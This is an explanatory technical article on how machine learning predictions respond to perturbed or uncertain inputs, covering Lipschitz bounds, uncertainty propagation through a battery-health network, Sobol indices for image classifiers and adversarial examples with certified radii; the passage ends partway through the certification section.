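# How sensitive machine learning predictions are to new and uncertain test data

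## What it means for a prediction to be sensitive

In machine learning, the sensitivity of a model is how much its output changes when its input changes. A model, in this sense, is the function that training leaves behind. It takes an input x, which might be the pixels of a photograph, a row of blood measurements or a question in English, and returns an output f(x): a label, a number or a set of probabilities. Training sets the numbers inside the function, its weights. Some systems go on adjusting their weights after release, but many keep them fixed, and then the same x gives the same f(x) every time. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random still computes the same probabilities for those words.)

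A machine learning model's inputs can vary because sensors drift, two people photograph the same street from different angles, or a hospital replaces its scanner. Engineers, economists and climate scientists have long used sensitivity analysis to check how much uncertain inputs affect the results of their mathematical models. For a learned model, the usual check is to make a specified change to the input, called a perturbation, and see how the output changes. The perturbation may be random noise, a natural change such as fog, or the most damaging change that someone can find. In medical statistics, "sensitivity" has an unrelated meaning, the share of sick people whom a test correctly identifies.

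### Three questions about the same model

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) uses the example of a classifier that reads a scan of a patient's eye and returns a probability of retinal disease. If a technician scans the same eye twice under slightly different lighting, the sensitivity of the prediction is how much the probability changes between the two scans. This depends on how the model f behaves near one input, and it can be measured without a diagnosis by running the model on both scans.

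Sensitivity can also mean how much the classifier's accuracy changes when it is measured on scans from a different hospital. Measuring this requires the correct diagnoses, and the accuracy can change even though the classifier responds to each input exactly as before. A draft ISO standard on statistical tests of robustness (2025) describes a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women that ends up with 80% male speakers. If it gets, say, 96% of women's words right and 90% of men's, its accuracy falls from 93% to 91.2% solely because the mix of speakers changed. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The term also covers new kinds of input, as when a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco has to drive through snow in Boston.

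Finally, the classifier may receive a scan unlike any in its training data, from an unfamiliar device or of something that is not an eye. It often has no good way to raise its stated uncertainty in response. Rudner and Toner give the example of a zip code reader whose scores for the ten digits must add up to one, even if the image shows a squashed bug. Adding a "none of the above" option does not solve this, because developers rarely have data that represent everything the option would have to cover.

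A good result on one of these questions does not guarantee a good result on the others. For example, a classifier whose predictions don't change with lighting can still be less accurate at a hospital where the disease looks different, even as it reports 99% confidence.

### Slopes, local and global

Suppose f takes a single number x and returns the probability p = sigmoid(4x − 2), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, and its slope is 4p(1 − p). At x = 0.5 the probability is 0.5 and the slope is 1. At x = 1.5 the probability is 0.98 and the slope is about 0.07. If a sensor measures x with an error of standard deviation 0.1, the output's standard deviation is about 0.10 at x = 0.5 and about 0.007 at x = 1.5. Multiplying the slope by the error is the simplest form of uncertainty propagation,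 which means working out the distribution of the output from the distribution of the input.

With several inputs, there is one slope for each, and the list of slopes is called the gradient. If there are also several outputs, the slopes form a table called the Jacobian, which holds the partial derivative of every output with respect to every input. One example is softmax, the function most classifiers use to turn one raw score per class into probabilities. With two classes and equal scores, both probabilities are 0.5, and the Jacobian's four entries are 0.25 for each probability with respect to its own score and −0.25 with respect to the other score. Raising both scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged because the entries cancel. If one score rises and the other falls by the same small amount, each probability changes by about half that amount.

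These measures are all local, meaning they describe f at one point. Their global counterpart is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in a region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the rule that connects the two for a smooth function of several inputs with one output. If the region is convex (has no gaps or dents), the constant equals the length of the longest gradient in it. The slope of the plain sigmoid is at most 1/4, so sigmoid(4x − 2) has a Lipschitz constant of 4 × 1/4 = 1, and its slope reaches that value at x = 0.5. At x = 1.5 the constant is still a valid bound, but it is about fourteen times the actual slope.

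Loose bounds of this sort are common, even for simple components. Many papers took the Lipschitz constant of softmax to be 1 until Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that it is 1/2. Bounds for whole networks are much looser. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so it is impractical for large networks, and the faster alternative is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. This assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, and in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Luo and colleagues review a 2018 result by Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman that if the main directions of successive layers were unrelated, the product would be too large by a factor of about π for every layer after the first. For ten layers, that comes to roughly 30,000. The main directions in real networks are related, so this figure is only a rough guide.

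One can also estimate the Lipschitz constant from below, since the slope measured at any point is a lower bound. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the simplest lower and upper bounds across various architectures and datasets and found the lower bound remarkably accurate. However, it does not rule out steeper slopes at points that were not sampled.

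Sensitivity can be measured as an average over small input changes or as the worst case among them, and this choice matters as much as the one between local and global measures. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) uses an average measure. If independent random noise of small variance ε is added to every input, the expected squared change in the output is about ε times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, which is the square of its Frobenius norm. A worst-case measure uses the direction in which a change of given length moves the output furthest. In the two-class softmax example, the worst direction gives a ratio of 0.5 and a random one about 0.35, so the two measures differ little. But the gap grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the worst small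 change moves a single output about 390 times as far as a typical random change of the same length. A classifier can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail on a deliberately designed change.

### What a stated probability leaves uncertain

The sigmoid example contains three kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. At x = 0.5 the model gives a probability of one half. If the model is right, half the cases with this x turn out one way and half the other. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the data that more training data would not remove. The coefficients 4 and −2 came from a finite training set, and a different sample would have produced slightly different ones. This is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as more training data arrives. Finally, x came from a sensor, so its true value might be 0.4 or 0.6. This is input uncertainty. The model receives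 only the number 0.5, so someone has to supply the sensor's error distribution separately.

Aleatoric uncertainty, usually called irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of input features. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce it. For example, two patients who look identical on an eye scan may differ on a blood test.

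The most common way to measure the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty uses an ensemble, a set of predictions from several models or several perturbed inputs whose spread serves as a measure of uncertainty. If two models process the same scan and both return a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5, which carries one bit of uncertainty for a yes-or-no question. Each model alone is just as uncertain, so the method counts the whole bit as aleatoric. If one model instead returns 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average and the total uncertainty stay the same, but each model alone has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. The method counts the remaining 0.92 bits, which come from the models' disagreement, as epistemic.

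Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that people trust this arithmetic too much. With finite data, the 0.92 is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and the estimate can be very poor. They also object to treating low uncertainty as evidence of accuracy, and to assuming that epistemic uncertainty alone must rise as inputs move away from the training data. A model's uncertainty describes its own predictive distribution, and only outside data can settle whether that distribution matches the world.

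Calibration compares a model's stated probabilities with observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, then of all the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease, 80% do show disease. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, and it is specific to a population. For example, a model that ignores the scan and returns 0.3 for every patient is perfectly calibrated in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease. In a clinic where 10% have it, the same output is three times the actual rate. More generally, Rudner and Toner point out that a well-calibrated model is not guaranteed to remain so on data that differ meaningfully from its training data.

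### Stable and wrong

Low sensitivity cannot be the goal in itself. A model that makes the same prediction for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no lighting change, sensor error or malicious edit can change its output, but it is useless for telling sick patients from healthy ones.

The sigmoid model has a milder version of the same defect. Its prediction of 0.98 at x = 1.5 is stable because the curve flattens as p approaches 1. But if only 60% of real cases at x = 1.5 turn out positive, 0.98 is much too high, and a sensor ten times as precise would not correct it.

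Across thousands of trained networks and four image datasets, Novak and colleagues found that a lower average Jacobian norm went with better performance on new images. The norm is less reliable for single images. Those with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. A high norm is therefore a reason to doubt a prediction, but a low norm is only weak evidence that the prediction is correct, because confidence lowers the norm even when the prediction is wrong.

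A model's output should change when the right answer changes, and by as much. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define this for classification using an oracle, an imagined judge who always gives the correct label. They call a perturbation semantic if it changes the oracle's label and a nuisance if it doesn't. A classifier can fail by responding to a nuisance or by not responding to a semantic change. To test for the second failure, they built an image classifier that can run backwards, from output to image. They kept the class scores from one image, replaced the rest of the output with that of another, and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The resulting images looked like different objects, but the network gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

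Making a classifier less sensitive to changes that don't matter can make it miss changes that do. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a proven guarantee. For 87% of test images, it would keep giving the correct original label under any alteration that changed no pixel's brightness by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes within that limit can turn a 3 into something people read as a 5. When an algorithm altered digits in this way, the classifier agreed with people on 60% of them. When the changes were made by hand, it agreed on 12%, about what guessing would achieve. The guarantee still held, but a fixed limit on brightness changes does not separate changes that matter from those that don't. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing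 a distance measure that always respects the correct labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

By the same standard, a language model should change its answer when an edit changes the meaning of a question, but not when the question is only paraphrased. The evidence is mixed on whether models respond to changes in meaning. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven leading models rarely adjusted their reasoning when a familiar puzzle was minimally changed. But in *GeoLaux* (2025), changing the numbers in 159 geometry problems made no significant difference to the models' performance, and the models almost never gave the old answers. The difference may arise because models can fall back on a memorised solution to a well-known puzzle but not to a new geometry problem.

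For numerical predictions, "by as much" means that the slope of f should match the slope of the true relationship, however steep. Novak and colleagues therefore warn against applying their result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to prefer functions that respond little to changes in input. ISO (2023), an earlier part of the same series of standards, advises against applying stability requirements to chaotic systems and notes that any stability test depends on knowing the expected output in advance.

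Telling whether a change in a model's input is real or a measurement error requires information from outside the model. Suppose the measured input x rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the predicted probability p rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the underlying quantity has really increased and the true probability has risen as the model predicts, the new prediction is correct. If the quantity is still 0.5 and the sensor is off by 0.1, the new prediction is ten percentage points too high. The model receives 0.6 in both cases, so it returns the same prediction.

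## A battery-health model with uncertain measurements

Measurement laboratories often have that kind of outside information, because they study how wrong their instruments can be. Thompson and McCrory (2026), of the UK's National Physical Laboratory, show how to carry it through a neural network in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*. Their example is a small network that estimates a lithium-ion cell's state of health, which is the charge the cell can still hold as a fraction of its nominal capacity.

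An electric car's cells need replacing once they drop to about 70–80% of their original capacity, but they can still store energy in a home. Before reselling them, someone has to measure each cell's remaining capacity. The usual test is a full charge and discharge, which takes a long time. Impedance spectroscopy is quicker. It measures how the cell responds to alternating current at many frequencies, and engineers then fit a simple electrical circuit that would respond in the same way. The circuit has 12 coefficients, and the network uses two of them, a resistance and a capacitance.

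The dataset has 165 samples, all from cells with a state of health above 75%. Thompson and McCrory trained on 124 of them and kept 41 for testing, then dropped one test sample because its state of health was outside the range of the training data. The network has 12 hidden units. Each takes a weighted sum of the two inputs, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The prediction is a weighted sum of the 12 results plus another constant.

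The input uncertainty comes from temperature, which affects a cell's impedance and is never perfectly even inside a test chamber. To estimate its effect, researchers drew 1,000 temperatures from a range one kelvin wide, adjusted each measured spectrum to each temperature and refitted the circuit. This gives 1,000 slightly different pairs of coefficients for every cell. The input model is a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the recorded pair, with the same variances and covariance as the 1,000 pairs. It leaves out at least two other sources of error: the impedance meter's calibration and cells never fully settling before a measurement.

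### First-order propagation

With one input, first-order propagation multiplies the slope by the error, as in the sigmoid example. With several inputs, it also has to account for errors that move together. Suppose the input x has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a table with the variance of each input on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Close to μ, a smooth function is nearly flat, so

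f(x) ≈ f(μ) + J(x − μ),

where J is the Jacobian at μ. The first term is constant, so all the variation comes from J(x − μ). Its variance is the average of J(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀJᵀ, and the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ is Σ by definition. Therefore

output variance ≈ JΣJᵀ.

For two inputs with slopes j₁ and j₂, variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the output variance is j₁²v₁ + j₂²v₂ + 2j₁j₂c. If the slopes are 2 and 1 and both input variances are 1, the output variance is 5 when the inputs are independent. A covariance of 0.8 raises it to 8.2, and a covariance of −0.8 lowers it to 1.8, so ignoring the covariance can make the estimated output variance much too small or much too large.

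The formula is exact for linear models and needs only one evaluation of the slopes. Physicists and engineers have long used it, and *Analytical Uncertainty Propagation in Neural Networks* applies it to trained networks from the semiconductor industry. The formula is inaccurate when the slope changes within the range of the input's uncertainty, and a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero.

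### The exact answer for a ReLU

Suppose the weighted sum W inside a hidden unit is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The ReLU's slope at 0.5 is 1, so linearization gives its output a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. But W is negative 31% of the time, and the ReLU sets those values to zero, which raises the mean and reduces the variance.

The exact values come from a short integral. Write W = μ + σz, where z is a standard normal variable with density φ(z) and cumulative distribution Φ(z). The output is zero unless z is greater than −μ/σ, so its mean is the integral of (μ + σz)φ(z) from −μ/σ upwards. The integral of φ(z) over that range is Φ(μ/σ), and the integral of zφ(z) is φ(μ/σ), which gives

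mean = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

Integrating (μ + σz)²φ(z) in the same way gives the mean square:

mean square = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ).

The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. For μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, Φ is 0.691 and φ is 0.352. The mean is 0.346 + 0.352 = 0.70, the mean square is 1.04, and the variance is 0.55. Linearization overstates this variance by about 80%. At μ = 3, W is almost never negative, so the two methods nearly agree, and the exact variance is 0.998. At μ = −0.5, the slope is zero, so linearization gives zero output variance, while the exact variance is 0.17.

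The unscented transform is a compromise between these two methods. *The Unscented Transform* (2020) traces it to Jeffrey Uhlmann's 1995 PhD thesis. The method replaces the input distribution with a few points that have the same weighted mean and covariance, runs the model on each point and takes the weighted mean and variance of the outputs. For a single Gaussian input, one common choice is the mean, with weight 2/3, and the points √3 standard deviations to either side, with weight 1/6 each. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the points are −1.23, 0.5 and 2.23, and the ReLU turns them into 0, 0.5 and 2.23. Their weighted mean is 0.71 and their weighted variance is 0.50, which is much closer to the exact answer than the linearization result. The unscented transform needs no slopes and only a few runs of the model (five for the battery network's two inputs).

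Mean and variance of a ReLU's output when its input has standard deviation 1:

| Input mean | Linearization | Unscented transform | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.21 and 0.21 | 0.20 and 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.55 |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 3.00 and 1.00 |

Neither shortcut is accurate for every function. In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, Kuang and Lin (2026) give a counterexample for each, using the sine function. If x has mean 0 and variance 9, linearization gives sin(x) a variance of 9, but the true variance is about 0.5 because sin(x) stays between −1 and 1. The unscented transform wrongly estimates a variance of zero if the sine wave crosses zero at every chosen point.

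However, *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) shows that linearization gives the optimal Gaussian approximation for a ReLU in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. In the example with μ = 0.5, the ReLU's output is exactly zero 31% of the time. Any Gaussian with some spread gives that single value a probability of zero, so it must be off by at least 0.31. The linearized Gaussian is off by exactly 0.31, because it matches the true distribution perfectly above zero. It still gets the variance badly wrong, so which approximation is best depends on what the user needs.

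### From one unit to the whole network

Exact variances for the 12 hidden units are not enough to find the variance of the battery network's output, since all of the units depend on the same two measurements. A network with just two hidden units shows the problem. ReLU(W) − ReLU(−W) always equals W, so if W has variance 1, so does the output. With W centred at 0.5, the variances of the two units are 0.55 and 0.17. Adding them as if the units were independent gives 0.72. The missing 0.28 comes from their covariance, which is −0.14. (One unit is zero whenever the other is positive, and the minus sign between them turns the negative covariance into extra variance.)

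The battery network has 66 pairs of hidden units, and each pair needs a covariance. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published the formulas for a single ReLU in 1999. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, expressed the covariance of two ReLUs as an infinite series in the correlation between their inputs. Thompson and McCrory replaced the series with a four-term formula that requires only the standard one- and two-dimensional Gaussian integrals, which statistical software already provides. The other steps are linear, and no part of the calculation approximates the network. The first weighted sums are Gaussian because the input is, and the variance of the prediction is βᵀΓβ, where Γ is the covariance matrix of the 12 ReLU outputs and β is the vector of their final weights.

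### Checking against random draws

Monte Carlo propagation gets the same answer without this algebra. It draws many inputs from the input distribution, runs the model on each, and takes the mean and variance of the outputs. It works for any model that can be run, however irregular. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), sets out the procedure for measurement scientists.

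Random sampling converges slowly. The average of n independent draws has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of one output. For the ReLU with μ = 0.5, s is 0.74, so 10,000 draws give the mean to within about 0.007, and one more decimal place takes a million draws. Rare events need even more draws, about 100 million to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10%.

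Thompson and McCrory used this known rate of convergence to test their formulas. For each of the 40 test samples, they compared the formulas with Monte Carlo estimates from increasing numbers of draws, and took the root-mean-square difference over all the samples:

| Draws | Difference in means | Difference in variances |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.00031 |
| 10,000 | 0.00065 | 0.00011 |
| 100,000 | 0.00020 | 0.000033 |
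| 1,000,000 | 0.000068 | 0.000010 |

The differences keep falling in proportion to 1/√n, whereas they would stop shrinking at some point if the formulas were slightly wrong. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the fitted slopes are −0.504 for the means and −0.497 for the variances, compared with a theoretical −0.5.

This is good evidence that the formulas are right for this network, but it doesn't show whether the network is right about batteries. The figures give some reason to doubt that it is. The error of a Monte Carlo mean is s/√n, where s is the output standard deviation and n is the number of draws, so a difference of 0.0022 at 1,000 draws implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.07. An earlier version of the test used a Gaussian process (a smoother type of model) with the same two inputs. Its difference at 1,000 draws was only 0.0001, which implies a standard deviation of about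 0.003. If both sets of figures are on the same scale, the network is roughly twenty times as sensitive to the same temperature errors. In that case, the two models can't both have the right slopes, and propagating the uncertainty exactly doesn't show which one does.

Thompson (2024), in *Analytical results for uncertainty propagation through trained machine learning regression models*, lists several advantages of formulas over sampling: they are often exact, anyone can reproduce them without storing the random draws, and they make it easier to see where the uncertainty comes from. They also need less computation beyond a certain level of accuracy. However, they usually give only the mean and variance, while Monte Carlo gives the whole distribution. For example, for the ReLU with μ = 0.5, the mean plus or minus two standard deviations runs from −0.79 to 2.19, though the output can never be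 negative. Formulas also require the network's weights, so a tester who can run a model but not see its weights has to use Monte Carlo or the unscented transform.

### Deeper networks

The formulas stop being exact at the second hidden layer. They assume that the input to each ReLU is Gaussian, but the first layer's outputs are not Gaussian because each has a spike at zero. One can still calculate the exact mean and covariance of their weighted sums, but the next ReLU's output depends on the full shape of the sums' distribution.

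The usual solution is to treat it as Gaussian anyway. At each layer, the method computes the mean and covariance, replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, and continues. Suppose a first-layer unit outputs X = ReLU(W), with W again centred at 0.5, and a second-layer unit computes ReLU(X − 1). This is the same as ReLU(W − 1), so the exact mean is 0.20 and the exact variance is 0.17, as in the top row of the earlier table. The layer-by-layer method treats X − 1 as a Gaussian with mean −0.30 and variance 0.55. It gives a mean of 0.17 and a variance of 0.11, so the variance is about a third too low after only one extra layer.

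A single unit feeding another is an unfavourable case for the Gaussian approximation. In a wide network, each second-layer unit adds up many first-layer outputs, and sums of many quantities tend to look Gaussian if the quantities are not too closely related. Wright and colleagues call this a loose justification, and the approximation can fail completely when the justification doesn't apply. In an example from Kuang and Lin, the first unit outputs either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the second switches on only when its input exceeds 3. The second unit therefore never switches on, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as its input would exceed 3 about 2% of the time. The resulting error in the final variance grows with the weight the network applies to the second unit's output, and it has no upper limit.

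The approximation still tends to do much better than the alternatives. Kuang and Lin derived exact covariances for ReLU and several other functions and tested the layer-by-layer method on random networks of 36 different designs. They used KL divergence to measure how far each method's output distribution was from the Gaussian with the true mean and covariance. When the input uncertainty was large, the median divergence was 340 times as high for linearization as for their method, and 33 times as high for the original form of the unscented transform. They proved that for smooth activation functions, halving the input's standard deviation divides their method's error by about 16, compared with 4 for linearization. Their formulas don't cover softmax, so they don't apply to the attention layers of language models.

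These results do not rule out simpler methods for particular networks. In *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, Diamzon and Venturi (2025) studied networks with leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope below zero where ordinary ReLUs have none. A suitable linearization gave accurate statistics even for large input changes, but they tested it on only one multi-layer network.

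Other researchers have dropped the Gaussian assumption. Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, use a mixture of several Gaussians, which can represent a lopsided or many-peaked distribution, and split its components where one Gaussian is too crude. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) compute the exact output distribution for ReLU networks of any depth when the input density is piecewise polynomial. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, so they can integrate region by region, but the number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

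Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, keep the layer-by-layer approach but also use higher-order cumulants to track how far each layer departs from a Gaussian. These quantities describe features such as skew and are zero for a Gaussian. In ReLU networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units, their estimates of the mean output beat Monte Carlo at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events, where sampling is weakest. But training gives weights a structure that the theory doesn't cover, so the results may not carry over to trained networks.

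All of these methods send an uncertain input through a model once. An AI weather model uses each forecast as the input to the next, so an uncertain input passes through the model at every step.

### What a fixed model leaves out

Every calculation so far propagates uncertainty through a network whose weights are treated as certain. This ignores the epistemic uncertainty from having only 124 training samples, and the scatter in state of health among cells with the same two coefficients. It also does not account for measurement errors that differ between training and use, as when a hospital adopts a model trained on data from another hospital's instruments.

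For the battery data, reporting only the propagated uncertainty would give a range that is far too narrow. The Gaussian process had a root-mean-square error of 0.055 on held-out samples, compared with about 0.003 from temperature, so temperature accounts for less than 1% of the squared error.

Thompson defends the fixed-model calculation as a way to separate one source of uncertainty from the others. The calculation is also complete if the quantity of interest is the model's output rather than the battery's state. A later paper, *Analytical results for combined data and model uncertainty for machine learning regression* (Thompson, 2025), adds the model's uncertainty to that of the inputs for the same battery problem.

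Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, combine input uncertainty and model error by sampling twice. They draw inputs and run the model as usual, then replace each output with many draws from a distribution that describes the model's error at that output. They estimate this distribution by comparing predictions with reference values. In one example, a network estimates a battery's state of charge, or how full it is. For a prediction of 85.8%, the inputs contributed an uncertainty of 1.4 percentage points and the model 0.3, and the combined figure was 1.5 (1.43 if calculated from the rounded components). That may still be too low, because the network's root-mean-square error was 2.69 points. However, this is an average over all charge levels, and the error near 86% could be smaller.

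### Which input causes the variance

Once the output variance is known, the next question is which measurement to improve. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, answer it by dividing the variance among the inputs. The first-order index of an input a is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned the true value of a:

first-order index of a = Var(E[f | a]) / Var(f),

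where E[f | a] is the average output for a given value of a. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if one learned the true value of every input except a. It includes the effects that a has only in combination with other inputs.

If f = 2a + b + ab, where a and b are independent standard normal variables, the three terms are uncorrelated and have variances of 4, 1 and 1, so the total variance is 6. For a given a, the average of f is 2a, which has variance 4, so the first-order index of a is 4/6, or 0.67. The index of b is 1/6, or 0.17. The remaining 0.17 comes from the interaction between a and b. The total indices are 0.83 for a and 0.33 for b, and they add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. First-order propagation at a = b = 0 leaves out the interaction because it uses only the slopes, 2 and 1, so it gives a variance of 5 instead of 6.

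Monte Carlo sampling can estimate the indices for a model without a convenient formula. The standard method draws two independent sets of N samples and swaps one input variable at a time between them. This takes N(d + 2) model runs for d input variables, or 4,000 runs if N is 1,000 and there are two variables.

The division relies on the inputs being independent. Suppose f = a + b, where a and b each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The output variance is 3.6. Because a and b are correlated, the average of f given a is 1.8a, which has variance 3.24. The first-order index of a is therefore 0.9, and so is that of b, so together the inputs appear to explain 180% of the variance. Their total indices are only 0.1 each, because little variance remains once either input is known. An input can even have a high first-order index when the function doesn't use it. If f = a, with the same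 correlation, b has a first-order index of 0.64.

The battery model has this problem because each temperature draw changes the resistance and the capacitance together. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of the two coefficients causes the output variance. Indices for separate physical causes, such as chamber temperature, settling time and meter calibration, would be better, but the input model for these data includes only temperature.

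### Sobol indices on a production line

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, avoided correlated inputs by choosing the perturbations themselves. They tested a classifier that sorts photographs of aluminium welds into good welds and five types of defect. They varied one photograph's brightness from zero to twice the original, its rotation by up to 30 degrees either way and its tilt by up to 20 degrees. They drew 1,000 combinations of these changes. The output was the classifier's probability, converted to log-odds so that it could take any value.

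They then fitted a polynomial to the 1,000 results using polynomial chaos, which builds the polynomial from terms that are uncorrelated under the chosen input distribution. The polynomial's variance is therefore the sum of the variances of its terms. The function f = 2a + b + ab is already in this form, and squaring its coefficients gives the variances 4, 1 and 1 used above. For the weld classifier, the first-order index of tilt is the sum of the variances of all the terms that contain only tilt, divided by the total variance.

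Tilt had the largest index, at 0.37, followed by brightness at 0.17 and rotation at 0.11. Interactions made up the remaining 35% of the variance, which varying one setting at a time would have missed. The largest interaction was between brightness and tilt, at 0.16. The polynomial fitted well, with a relative error of 0.057.

The second test used a classifier from BMW's factories that checks whether workers have mounted the right emblem on a car. This time the group took 100 real photographs of the emblem at different angles and under different lighting. The interaction between brightness and rotation had the largest index, at 0.40, followed by rotation at 0.37 and brightness at 0.23. These numbers are less certain because the polynomial's relative error was 0.23.

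Bahr and colleagues point out that the indices for one fixed image may not hold for others. The indices also depend on the chosen ranges, so a factory where cameras never tilt by more than two degrees could get a very different ranking. Because the indices are shares of the total variance, they don't show how large that variance is.

The indices also do not separate faults from correct responses. Rotating a photograph of a weld does not change the type of defect, so a large change in the classifier's output is a fault. But at a brightness of zero the photograph is completely black, so the classifier should become less confident. The index for brightness combines faulty and correct changes in a single number.

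## An image classifier: how much change flips one prediction

A factory acts on the weld classifier's label, and its log-odds can change a great deal before the label does. For a single photograph, the practical question is how much change it takes to flip the label. Researchers have answered it with four different quantities:

- the length of the smallest change that flips the label
- a radius within which a proof rules out any flip
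- the probability that a natural change, such as sensor noise, flips the label
- the amount of error in the model's assumed distribution of the data that the prediction survives

For a linear classifier, the distance to the nearest flip, the largest radius within which the label provably stays the same, and the probability of a flip under random noise are easy to calculate and closely related. Suppose the label is the sign of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. At the point (3, 4), the score is 20. It falls fastest straight towards the boundary, by 5 per unit of distance, so the nearest flip is 20/5 = 4 units away. The largest provable radius is therefore also 4. If each input has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2, the label flips with probability Φ(−4/2), or 2.3%. A neural network's boundary is usually curved, so the three quantities can rank the same predictions differently.

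### The smallest change that flips the label

Two groups independently discovered that this distance can be tiny. Battista Biggio and colleagues treated it as a security problem and showed that malicious changes to an input could evade a classifier (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered images adversarial examples (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They used a computer search to alter photographs of various objects so that a leading network of the time labeled them as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in a standard image file. Other networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of the altered images.

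Random noise is far less damaging than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues adversarially altered handwritten digits by about 0.06 per pixel, a classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. With random noise of standard deviation 1, which made the digits hard for people to read, accuracy was still 51%. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds.

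In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a simpler cause, that networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function, tiny changes to many pixels add up when they all push the output the same way, so the worst change can have hundreds of times the effect of a random one. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates that the problem is not limited to the networks of 2013.

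An attack, meaning any search for a change that flips the label, gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest flip. If it finds a flip at a distance of 0.8, there may be another at 0.3 that it missed. When a network has a complicated boundary, a search that improves its answer step by step can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. An attack that finds no flip doesn't even give an upper bound, and a better attack might still find one.

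The most successful empirical defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that one usually can't tell whether such a classifier's prediction is robust, only that a specific attack failed to change it. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had passed their original tests.

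A complete verifier either proves that no flip exists within a given distance or finds one, which removes this uncertainty. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete. As of 2019, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 hidden units, and even networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

### A lower bound from the Lipschitz constant

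Proving a lower bound on the distance to the nearest flip is easier than finding the exact distance. A certified radius is such a bound, because a proof guarantees that the label stays the same within it. The exact distance is between the certified radius and the size of the smallest change an attack has found that flips the label.

A Lipschitz constant, L, is enough to calculate such a radius. Suppose a classifier's two highest scores for a photograph are 3 and 1, and changing the photograph moves the list of scores by at most L times the length of the change. In the worst case, the top score falls and the second rises by the same amount, so the gap of 2 between them shrinks by √2 × L per unit of input change. No change shorter than 2/(√2 × L) can close the gap. If L is 1, the certified radius is about 1.41.

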